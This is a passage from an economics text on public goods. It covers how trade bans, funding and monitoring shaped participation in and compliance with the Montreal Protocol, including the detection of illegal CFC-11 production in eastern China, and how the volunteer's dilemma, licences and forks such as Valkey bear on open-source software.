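The calculation changes if non-members tax the members' goods in return. Let c be what a country earns from a partner when both impose tariffs, which is less than b but more than d. The tipping point becomes

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / [2(b − c)].

If b − c is 0.5, this comes to 7.5, so a country gains by joining only if at least eight others have joined. Retaliation weakens the incentive to join, because members lose trade with all non-members, while non-members recover part of their losses.

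Retaliation also makes joining the riskier choice, because the tipping point is then always more than half the number of other countries. A government that thought each of the others equally likely to join or stay out would expect 4.5 of them to join, and so would stay out. Without retaliation, the same government would narrowly be willing to join, because 4.5 is above the tipping point of 4.2.

An outsider's promise not to retaliate against tariffs is hard to believe, because retaliating is in its interest once the tariffs are in place. Yet non-members of the Montreal Protocol did not start a trade war. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, noted that no country had complained to the World Trade Organization about the bans, even though they appeared to break its rule against discriminating between trading partners. One likely reason is that the bans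 covered few goods, so a country that lost its CFC trade with members could still sell them everything else.

Barrett also explains why the members' threat to restrict trade was believable. Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides, so a government may threaten it and then back down. But members had a reason to carry out this threat, because otherwise the CFC production they gave up would move abroad. Jagers and colleagues point out that a firm that relocated to a non-member would lose access to the members' markets, which removed much of the benefit of relocating. Members could instead have punished other countries for making CFCs by making them again too, but that would have damaged their own ozone layer.

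In Barrett's view, getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply. The worst a member is likely to do is pollute as much as it would outside the treaty, so a penalty big enough to keep it from leaving should also keep it from cheating. That holds only if other members notice the cheating, and they were slow to notice when factories in China illegally made CFC-11.

Barrett doubted that trade bans would work for climate change. Making almost anything emits some greenhouse gases, so a ban would have to cover nearly all trade, and working out the emissions behind each imported good is nearly impossible. The Montreal Protocol faced a small version of this problem with goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. Its members never restricted those goods, and Barrett concluded that they had not needed to.

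### Linking trade to a public good in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea with students at two German universities, in groups of five. Each player had a red card and a black card and handed in one of them each round. As in the ten-party game, handing in a red card gave 2 tokens to everyone in the group, and handing in a black card gave 5 to the player alone. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

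The groups could play two versions of the game. In the separate version, players always received their full gains from trade, so choosing black always earned a player more. In the linked version, players earned trade income only from people who had chosen the same colour. This amounts to contributors and free riders taxing each other. Because every linked game included this retaliation, the experiment cannot show how groups would have behaved without it.

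Trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in half the groups and 1 token in the other half. At the higher value, red was the better choice if at least three of the four other players chose it, and at the lower value only if all four did.

Every group played the separate version for five rounds, then voted on which version to play for the next five, and repeated the vote three more times. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the linked game on everyone. Under the multilateral rule, the linked game needed three of the five votes when trade was worth more and four when it was worth less. Those who had voted for it then had to play red for all five rounds, while the others could still choose either card. There were 20 groups for each combination of rule and trade value, or 400 students.

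| Rule and value of trade | Groups linking at first vote | Groups linking at last vote | Contributions in linked groups after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, high | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, low | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, low | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Before any vote, the groups contributed between 40 and 46 per cent of the time. By the end, those that kept trade separate contributed only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, so linking trade to contributions could clearly help. Groups tried linking sooner when one player could impose it (the unilateral rule), but that was also when it failed. With low trade values, every group under this rule tried linking, and fewer than half managed to coordinate. After failing under the unilateral rule, groups either kept failing or gave up on linking in 15 of 18 cases.

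Groups did better on average under the multilateral rule when trade was worth less. When trade was worth more, the average difference was not significant, because groups that hesitated to link missed several rounds of cooperation. The worst-off quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule in both cases.

In another 40 groups, the players voted by majority, but those who voted in favour did not have to play red afterwards. These groups did no better than groups under the unilateral rule. Knowing that several players were bound to contribute is what helped, and an entry threshold gives ratifying governments the same assurance.

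Many players at first voted against linking under the multilateral rule, although in theory nobody could lose by voting for it. Afterwards, those who had never played the linked game said they had expected the others to behave much the same in both versions. The threshold only removes the risk of moving first, so if a government similarly fails to see that it would change what others do, that government has no particular reason to ratify.

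The players were identical and risked only a few euros. Barrett and Dannenberg also assumed that trade would go smoothly if nobody linked it to anything else. In the real world, a failed attempt to link trade could damage trade relations that had been working well, so the failures under the unilateral rule are more worrying than the students' small losses suggest.

### Whether countries joined because others did

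Each ratification should have made the next more likely if the treaty had a tipping point, and less likely if free riding was the main problem, since every new member would have left the remaining countries with more protection and less reason to act.

Wagner, who had disputed Murdoch and Sandler's figures on early CFC cuts, tried to tell these apart in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016), using the dates when countries ratified. In the model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. Other countries' decisions can speed up or delay a country's ratification.

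*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, estimates that these measures brought ratification forward by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. That implies ratification would otherwise have taken about 4.7 years. Trade ties accounted for most of the effect, while reputation and a sense of fairness seem to have mattered less.

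In 2003, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg had found little sign that countries influenced one another's decisions. The two studies agree that free riding did not explain why countries stayed out, but they disagree about whether members led others to join.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Beron and colleagues modelled whether a country ratified, while Wagner modelled when. An influence that brings ratification forward by seven months could be clear from the ratification dates but hardly change the list of countries that had joined by a certain year.

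The ratification dates can also be explained in more than one way. Ten of the European Community's twelve members ratified between 16 and 30 December 1988. The treaty let the Community meet its consumption limits jointly only if all its members joined, so they had reason to ratify together even without the threat of a trade ban. New evidence of ozone loss, such as the findings of March 1988, could also have prompted many governments to act at about the same time. A statistical model can allow for some of this, but it is difficult to distinguish countries that influenced each other from countries that responded to the same news.

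Comparisons with other treaties give the trade explanation some support. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of six agreements and 175 countries in which a country's imports and exports helped to predict ratification only for the three agreements that restricted trade, including the Montreal Protocol. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman found that countries ratified later amendments to the Protocol faster after liberalising trade, and faster still if their trade deals included a commitment to the Protocol. Another study that Bellelli and colleagues describe, of 55 environmental agreements, found that those with entry thresholds and precise targets attracted more ratifications. However, governments don't choose these features at random, and may put thresholds into treaties they already expect many countries to join.

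Wagner's estimate is the best evidence that the tipping mechanism operated, but an effect of 12 per cent is modest. It suggests that trade led many countries to join sooner, though they would have joined anyway. We can't tell from it whether the trade bans could have led a country with strong reasons to refuse to join.

### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

India and China had such reasons, since they had done little of the damage and needed more refrigerators. Neither had signed by March 1990, more than a year after the treaty took effect. The trade bans were also less of a threat to them than to a small country, because both had huge home markets and could make their own CFCs. In the model, b − d was small for them.

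The 1987 treaty offered developing countries some concessions. A country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled CFCs or halons per person could delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. Richer members promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes, technical assistance and aid, but the treaty did not create a fund or specify an amount.

The delay made the treaty easier to accept, but it left room for a large increase in CFC use. China and India together had about two billion people around 1990. At the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, almost three-quarters of the world's output of the two main CFCs in 1974. Their actual use was far lower, but growth of even half that amount would have offset much of the richer countries' cuts.

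This gave developing countries a strong bargaining position. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that they could have used it to get more than they did. It also identifies the ten-year delay as a source of instability. A country could join, trade freely while its CFC industry grew, and face its first real cuts a decade later, with more factories to close. The treaty offered limited protection against withdrawal, since a developing country could leave only after four years under the cuts and with a year's notice.

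Before the London meeting of June 1990, Brazil, China, Egypt and India began estimating what switching to substitutes would cost them. Governments also argued about where the money would come from. According to a working-group report published by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, one delegation wanted to use the World Bank's existing resources. The source of the money was crucial to the recipients because if donors paid for new refrigerator factories by cutting other aid, developing countries would still bear the cost.

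The recipients largely won the argument. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, and the amended treaty published by the Ozone Secretariat requires contributions to come on top of other aid. The Fund has to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If a factory would have bought new machinery anyway, the Fund pays only the extra cost of the ozone-safe version. Because the costs must be "agreed", the two sides can dispute which ones count. Developing countries have the same voting power in those decisions as the countries that pay, an arrangement that *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls almost revolutionary.

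The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that Britain would give at least $9 million to the first three-year programme, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The timing suggests that the money mattered a great deal. But the London meeting also agreed to eliminate the main CFCs, so anyone building a CFC factory in 1991 was investing in a product with a shrinking market. That alone would not have paid for converting existing factories. More broadly, Bellelli and colleagues report that treaties with a fund or other help for developing countries are more likely to win ratifications.

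Fairness is another reason Barrett gives for combining payments with trade penalties. It is fair to punish a country that benefits from a treaty and leaves the work to others. A country that gains little from the treaty is not free riding by staying out, and punishing it forces it to pay for what others want. Once the Fund covered the extra costs, a developing country that still refused to join had a much weaker complaint about the trade bans.

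### Who pays the payers' share

Barrett argues that payments only moved the free-rider problem, so that the difficulty became getting rich countries to pay for emission cuts elsewhere rather than to make their own.

The ten-country example shows why. Suppose one country trades so little that no tariff would persuade it to join. Cutting its emissions would leave it worse off by 3 but would bring 2 to each of the other nine, or 18 in all. Together the nine could easily afford to compensate it, but if one of them paid the whole 3, it would get back only 2. They would have to split the payment, a third of a unit each, and each would like the other eight to cover its share. A country with an exceptionally large stake, as the United States seemed to have in the 1980s, might gain from paying alone, but most would not.

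The trade bans can't solve this second problem in the same way, because they apply to countries outside the treaty, and a government that gives too little to the Fund is still a member. Contributions therefore depend on bargaining every three years, both among donors and between donors and recipients.

The most recent round ended in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million, or 48 per cent, is carried over from earlier periods.

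The long negotiations fit Barrett's argument, and so does their outcome, since donors nearly halved the bill by counting money they had already given. But serious free riding would have left the Fund short of cash, and it had $335 million left over. Slow spending can explain the low new contributions at least as well as reluctance to pay. Governments were still adding an average of $120 million a year 36 years after they set up the Fund, although no higher authority could make them.

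The sums are also small for the countries paying them, and the Fund's purpose has changed. Members have phased out about 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and much of the Fund's remaining work concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and warm the climate but don't destroy ozone. The 2026 agreement is therefore a fairly easy test of whether rich countries will keep paying, and the total doesn't show how they divided the bill. It would be stronger evidence of free riding if a government fell behind on its share while the others made up the difference.

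## How violations of the ozone treaty are found and corrected

Trade bans and payments gave countries reasons to join the Montreal Protocol, but a member could still cheat if nobody noticed. Members check compliance mainly by asking each government for its own figures. That works fairly well when a country has missed a target and wants help. It failed when factories in China secretly produced CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Scientists discovered this by measuring the air.

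### From a national report to a suspension

Every year each member country tells the Ozone Secretariat how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported, and the Secretariat compares the figures with the country's limits. If a country has exceeded a limit or sent no figures, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments that serve two-year terms. Another member can also start a case, and a country can report itself.

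The Committee, which cannot punish anyone, asks the country for an explanation and usually for a plan with dated targets, then recommends a decision to the yearly meeting of all members. The procedure the members adopted in 1992 allows three responses. They nearly always start by offering money and technical help, but they can also issue a formal caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

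The decisions of November 2025 show the full range of responses to violations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), from a news service that covers UN environmental talks, records that 194 of the 198 members had sent in their 2024 data on time. The other four, including Iceland, were in breach because they were late. Libya was back within its limits, so the members closed its case. They asked Zambia to explain why it had missed its target. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines submitted a plan to comply only by 2035, and the members cautioned it and asked for a revised plan. North Korea had repeatedly broken its promised limits on HCFCs, which are less harmful substitutes for CFCs, so the members suspended all its HCFC trade with other members until it complies. This was the first such suspension, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report,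 13–17 July 2026* (2026), and came 33 years after the members adopted the procedure.

Such cases generally begin with a government's own figures. A government that expected punishment would have a reason to falsify them, so the mild response probably helps keep the reports honest. The procedure is therefore much better suited to countries that are unable to comply than to countries or companies that are hiding something.

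The Committee also depends on goodwill to fill its seats. At the same 2025 meeting, Czechia sought a vacant seat, Russia objected, and the argument ran past midnight. The members filled the seat only at a special meeting the following July. They have never taken a vote under the treaty, so one determined government can hold up even routine business.

### Russia and the smugglers

The first serious test came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine announced that they might not be able to give up CFCs by the 1996 deadline for rich countries. Their economies had shrunk badly after the end of communism, but the treaty did not class them as developing countries, so they had no claim on the Multilateral Fund. Russia mattered most, because it still made large quantities of CFCs and exported some.

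The Implementation Committee treated the five governments' request for more time as an admission that they would break the rules, which allowed it to act before they did. The members backed international aid for Russia on the condition that it provide better data and a timetable. They also restricted Russia's CFC exports, and Russia protested. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, then provided money, and a group of donor countries helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories. The factories stopped production at the end of 2000, about five years late. Because the aid and the pressure came together, it is hard to say how much each contributed, but pressure alone would not have paid for new equipment.

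Smuggling was a different problem because traders, rather than governments, were breaking the rules. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses at the end of 1995, but millions of their cars and refrigerators still used them, and the United States had also taxed new CFCs heavily. Factories in Russia and in developing countries could still make them cheaply. Some traders labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to import and look the same in a test. Others declared that a cargo was on its way to a third country, then sold it in the country it was passing through. In the mid-1990s, customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs among smuggled goods by value.

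National reports did little to expose this smuggling, since smuggled cylinders were recorded as something else or not at all. In 1997 the members agreed to license all imports and exports of the chemicals, so that officials could compare an exporter's papers with an importer's. Two other changes probably did as much as licensing to shrink the illegal trade: the Russian factories closed, which cut off a cheap supply, and old equipment was later scrapped, which removed the customers.

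### How a slower decline gave the factories away

According to national reports, the world had stopped making CFC-11 by the start of 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would leak it for decades, but less each year, so its decline in the air should have sped up. Instead, the decline slowed from 0.8 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012 to about 0.5 per cent a year between 2014 and 2018 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, 2021).

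Scientists can work out emissions from a change like this because CFC-11 leaves the air almost entirely by breaking down in the stratosphere. Over a year,

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and that 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by 0.8 per cent, or 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 0.5 per cent, or 25,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 75,000 tonnes. A change that looks tiny on a graph of concentrations can therefore mean that emissions have risen by a quarter.

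The real calculation uses air samples from 13 remote sites, run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and an international network called AGAGE. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions had averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, about 13,000 tonnes (24 per cent) above their 2002–2012 level.

The slower decline in CFC-11 could have had an innocent explanation. The rate at which the gas is destroyed varies from year to year with the winds in the stratosphere, and slower destruction would also have slowed the decline. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened at the same time. Air takes about a year to mix between the two, so a wider difference points to fresh emissions in the north. Old foam might also have begun to leak faster, perhaps as people demolished buildings. Chipperfield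 and colleagues judged this unlikely to account for the rise in emissions, although estimates of how much CFC-11 remains in old products are very uncertain.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote sites are good for measuring global totals because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but the mixing also makes it hard to tell where a gas came from. To trace a gas to its source, scientists need a station close enough to detect plumes of pollution before they disperse. Two stations were close enough, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan.

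When a plume arrives, a computer model of the winds traces the air back over the previous days. It estimates how much one tonne emitted in each area would have added to the reading at the station. Every reading then gives an equation:

reading = background level + the sum, over all areas, of (effect of one tonne from that area × tonnes emitted there).

Modellers estimate how many tonnes each area emits through inverse modelling, which uses thousands of readings taken in different winds to narrow down the pattern of emissions that fits them all. One reading isn't enough, because a large source far away may produce the same reading as a small one nearby.

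Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from these stations and reported in 2019 that at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise came from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the later figures, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

| | Whole world | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
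| Years of high emissions (from 2014) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Evidence from two related chemicals strengthened the case that factories were making new CFC-11. CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, and the process usually also yields some CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 in 2014–2017 and then fell back, a pattern that leaking old foam would not have caused.

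Nobody has located the source of the rest of the rise. Few regions have a station downwind that could detect such plumes, so the remaining CFC-11 may have come from other parts of China or from another country. The unexplained part may also be smaller than it seems, because the later estimate of eastern China's share is 60 per cent, plus or minus 40, which ranges from a fifth of the rise to all of it.

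### Why it went on for years, and why it stopped

Foam makers used CFC-11 because it works very well in insulating foam and was cheaper than the legal alternatives, as Chinese manufacturers told undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, in 2018. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and the producers had about five years before the rise became public in 2018. As in the repeated ten-party game, slow detection made cheating more attractive.

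The players in that game are countries, but the cheats here seem to have been firms. A firm that makes a few thousand tonnes of an illegal chemical is concerned with whether local inspectors will come, not with the future of the treaty. China's official figures showed no such production, so they gave the Implementation Committee no grounds to act. Once the findings were public, the Chinese government had to consider its reputation as well as its obligations, and its officials inspected foam companies and closed illegal production sites. In November 2018, the treaty's members asked their scientific panel for a full report.

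The usual explanation, that exposure stopped the cheating, is mostly right, but the dates don't fit it perfectly. As it would predict, global CFC-11 emissions were still about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 and dropped by 18,000 the next year. In eastern China, however, emissions in 2018 were already between the earlier high and the 2019 low, and NOAA dates the fall in production there to 2017 and 2018. The region's CFC-12 emissions fell suddenly around 2016. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the announcement, perhaps because China was already tightening pollution inspections generally, but yearly averages are too coarse to confirm this.

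The damage was limited. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions up to 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, which would delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Much of the illegal CFC-11 remains in foam inside walls and refrigerators and will leak out slowly. This is one reason nobody could certify that illegal production had ended completely. NOAA estimated that 2019 emissions were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without that production.

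### Where the treaty stands in late 2026

The figure of 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances phased out is based on national reports, which also showed no CFC-11 production after 2010. It excludes feedstocks, which are controlled chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The negotiators exempted feedstocks because they expected very little to escape.

Chlorine and bromine in the air from the controlled long-lived chemicals have continued to decline since 2022, according to preliminary scientific findings summarised in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025). The full four-yearly assessment is due at the end of the year, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) so far offers only an executive summary. The preliminary findings also show that production for feedstocks has increased. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026)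 describes research suggesting that leaks of feedstock chemicals, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. If so, the legal exemption for feedstocks could do more harm than the illegal CFC-11 did.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to compliance. According to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records because the polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, was unusually strong. The hole would have been even larger with the chlorine levels of the past.

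In 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. Countries must cut production and consumption of HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent, the richest by 2036 and the last developing countries by 2047. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

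That is a turnaround for chemicals whose use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016. But the hardest cuts are still to come, and most developing countries have so far only had to freeze their use, starting in 2024. Their limits depend largely on how much they used between 2020 and 2022, so some may have used more in those years to get a higher limit, as CFC producers may have done before 1987. The Secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, but this assumes that HFC emissions would otherwise have nearly tripled by 2050.

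Factory reports for one HFC, HFC-23, imply far lower emissions than air measurements do. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, and factories are supposed to destroy it. The treaty's experts estimate emissions both from the amounts that factories generate and destroy and from measurements of the air. In 2025 the estimate from air measurements was higher by between 9,600 and 13,300 tonnes a year. The treaty counts each tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the difference is equivalent to about 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

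If this is cheating, it differs from the CFC-11 case. A plant can do it by leaving its incinerator off, which saves the running costs, and doesn't need to make or sell anything in secret. Until about 2015, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying the gas, and the gap widened around the time that market ended. The experts pointed out the coincidence but called any link speculative.

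The diplomacy has also gone differently. In 2025 one delegation wanted the experts to look into the discrepancy in eastern China that began around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the members removed the reference. At Kigali in November 2026 they encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By then the discrepancy had lasted longer than the whole CFC-11 episode.

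More stations downwind of factories would help detect HFC-23 emissions and future violations. In 2025 the members considered ten possible locations and set aside $100,000 to study sites. A year later in Kigali, they could not agree on who would run the stations, pay for them, own the data and bear legal liability. Agreement is difficult because good measurements benefit every member, so each would rather another paid, and because a government that hosts a station may be helping to collect evidence against its own industry or its neighbour's. Meanwhile, the existing network is shrinking. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

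Members at the Kigali meeting also failed to agree on stronger licensing, better data reporting or new measures against illegal trade, even on a voluntary basis. When they discussed the same proposals a year earlier, several objected to the extra paperwork and to any link between a country's licensing system and its compliance record. They will discuss the proposals again in 2027.

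## Open-source software: private rewards, licences and the shortage of maintenance

Protecting the ozone layer required cuts from nearly every country that made CFCs, but one programmer can write a useful software feature for everyone, because copying it costs almost nothing. That makes a feature close to a best-shot good. Most users of an open-source program don't have to contribute, but somebody does, and each user would prefer that someone else do it.

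### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of n users would gain v from a new feature and lose c by writing it, where c is less than v. They all decide at once whether to write it. Everybody gains v if at least one of them does, and nothing otherwise.

The users are identical and can't agree whose turn it is, so the only stable outcome that treats them all alike is for each to write the feature with some probability. Let p be the chance that any one user waits instead. Writing the feature yields v − c for certain. Waiting yields v unless all n − 1 others also wait, which happens with probability p^(n−1). A user will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same:

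v − c = v(1 − p^(n−1)), so p^(n−1) = c/v.

The feature goes unwritten when all n users wait, which has probability p^n. Substituting for p gives

chance that nobody writes it = (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

The table shows the results when the feature costs a tenth of what it is worth to each user.

| Users | Chance that a given user writes it | Average number writing it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
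| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

Each user does less as the group grows, and the chance of failure rises from 1 per cent towards 10 per cent. Harder jobs fail far more often. If c is 80 per cent of v, two users fail 64 per cent of the time and a very large group fails nearly 80 per cent of the time. Yet a hundred users would together gain 125 times the cost. The table also shows wasted effort, since on average about two people write the same feature. Open-source projects reduce this waste by discussing planned work in public, so that one person can claim a task and others can leave it to them.

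There is no dilemma if one user benefits enough from writing the feature to do it whatever the others do. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, measured how common such people are. They put people in groups of two to eight and gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus. Any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum to help the member without a bonus, but only the first volunteer paid. Someone who only wanted that member to be helped should have waited until the last moment, in case another person volunteered. Yet when helping cost $1, 22 per cent volunteered at the first possible moment, and when it cost $4, 15 per cent did. When the experimenters promised to identify the helpers to everyone in the room, the figures were 36 and 19 per cent.

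Writing a program takes far more than $4 worth of effort, so eager volunteers must be much rarer in software. But a large crowd needs very few. Suppose one user in a thousand would write the feature regardless. A group of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such person, while a group of 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Larger groups then do better, as in Battaglini and Palfrey's one-volunteer case, unlike in the table.

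Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, showed that a group can settle on a volunteer who finds the job relatively burdensome, if that person is reliable. They suggested applying this to open-source software. Once everybody expects a certain programmer to fix things, nobody else has much reason to start, even if that programmer grows tired.

### What contributors get in return

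Many contributors need the software themselves. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, began work on what became curl in 1996 so that a chat program could look up exchange rates. Curl, which transfers data over the internet, now has roughly thirty billion installations. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, and Harvard researchers surveyed nearly 1,200 contributors in 2020, and needing a feature or a fix was among the most common reasons they gave. This motive works best for software that programmers use, which helps explain why open source dominates programming tools and web servers but not, say, accounting software for dentists.

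Reputation is another reward. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), pointed out that anyone can see who wrote which part of an open-source program and how well. Good work can therefore lead to job offers, and programmers have most reason to contribute where the people they want to impress will see it. Consistent with this, Il-Horn Hann and colleagues found that contributors to the Apache projects with a higher rank in the organisation earned 14 to 29 per cent more, while the number of contributions made no difference to pay. Good programmers might have earned both the rank and the salary anyway, so the study can't show how much the rank itself raised their pay.

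Contributors often say they work on open-source software because they enjoy it. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 developers and found that how creative people felt while working on a project was the best predictor of the hours they put in. Respondents may prefer to say that they love the work rather than that they want a better job. But enjoyment would also explain contributions that few employers will ever notice.

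Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh (2003) combined these rewards in their private-collective model. A free rider gets the finished code, but not the skills, pleasure, reputation or a program built around their own needs. These benefits are selective incentives in Olson's sense, but unlike a fine or a picket line, they don't need anyone to enforce them.

Companies contribute to open-source software to make money. Intel, for example, sells more chips if Linux runs well on them. Paid employees do most of the work on Linux, although thousands of volunteers have also worked on it and Bergstrom and colleagues use it as an example of what eager volunteers can achieve. In 2017 the Linux Foundation attributed only about 8 per cent of changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to unpaid developers, compared with nearly 15 per cent in 2012.

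A company that alters an open-source program for its own use could keep the changes to itself, but it would have to fit them into every new version. If the project accepts the changes, other developers help to keep them working. Boysel and Lawson (2026), in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, a Linux Foundation report, asked more than 500 managers about such savings. Contributions returned two to five times their cost on average, according to Linux Magazine's *Linux Foundation Reports that Open Source Delivers Better ROI*. The Linux Foundation has an interest in that result, and the companies that gain most from contributing are the most likely to do it. But contributing would make commercial sense even if the returns were much lower.

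### Modules, maintainers and licences

These rewards get people to write code, but a project still has to combine their work. Developers usually split a large program into modules, parts that someone can improve without understanding the rest. If a program would take 1,000 days to write and no user would spend more than ten days on it, nobody will write it alone, but 200 people might each spend five days on the part they need. With only a few developers, some parts may interest none of them. This may explain a result in Johnson (2002), *Open Source Software*, a theoretical study in which the effect of modular design on development depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a critical size.

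Anyone can propose a change, usually by sending a "pull request" through GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code. The project's maintainers accept or reject it. Most users install the official version, so these decisions determine which changes reach them.

Copyleft licences protect contributors against a different risk, that a company will improve a program volunteers wrote and sell the result without sharing the improvements. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the American programmer Richard Stallman first published in 1989. It requires anyone who distributes an altered version to release that version's code on the same terms. Linux uses it, so rival companies can contribute knowing that a competitor can't distribute a closed version of their work. Copyleft doesn't prevent free riding, because people may still use the program without contributing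 anything. The GPL's requirement also doesn't apply when a company runs the program on its own servers and sells access to it, because the company hasn't distributed a copy. A stricter licence, the AGPL, covers that case.

Permissive licences, such as BSD and MIT, let companies build closed products on the code. Many projects prefer them because they attract companies that would avoid copyleft. Under either kind of licence, contributors who lose faith in the maintainers can copy the whole project and develop the copy separately, which programmers call forking. Forks are rare among major projects because they divide the developers and force users to choose between versions, but maintainers who know a fork is possible have a reason to keep contributors on their side.

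### How Valkey split from Redis

Redis is a program that keeps data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. The Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo released it in 2009 under a permissive licence. Amazon and other cloud companies later sold access to it, and Redis Ltd, which had come to control the project, complained that they profited from the software without paying their share. On 20 March 2024, Redis Ltd announced that new versions would come under licences that stopped cloud companies from selling Redis as a service without its agreement. The permissive licence allowed this change, but it also allowed anyone else to keep developing the last open version.

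Developers began several forks within days, which created an assurance problem. A fork is worth joining only if enough others join it, and nobody could be sure which fork others would choose. On 28 March the Linux Foundation announced that it would host a fork named Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer who had helped to maintain Redis, was among its leaders. A neutral host and several large backers gave developers good reason to expect that others would choose Valkey too. A smaller fork, Redict, adopted a copyleft licence but never attracted comparable support.

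Valkey's developers published their first release in April and a substantially faster version in September. Several Linux distributors replaced Redis with Valkey. In May 2025 Redis Ltd made Redis open source again by adding the AGPL as a licence option.

The right to fork limited what Redis Ltd could do. But Valkey succeeded quickly because some of the world's richest companies sold services based on Redis and already employed people who knew the code. Volunteers with the same legal right would have struggled to succeed as quickly. The fork also partly resolved Redis Ltd's original complaint, since the cloud companies now had to do much more of the maintenance themselves.

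### What open source is worth, and how few people supply it

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that writing all widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion. They put the cost at $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much, if each company that used it had to write its own copy. Without it, companies would have to spend 3.5 times what they now spend on software, according to the study's abstract, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced.

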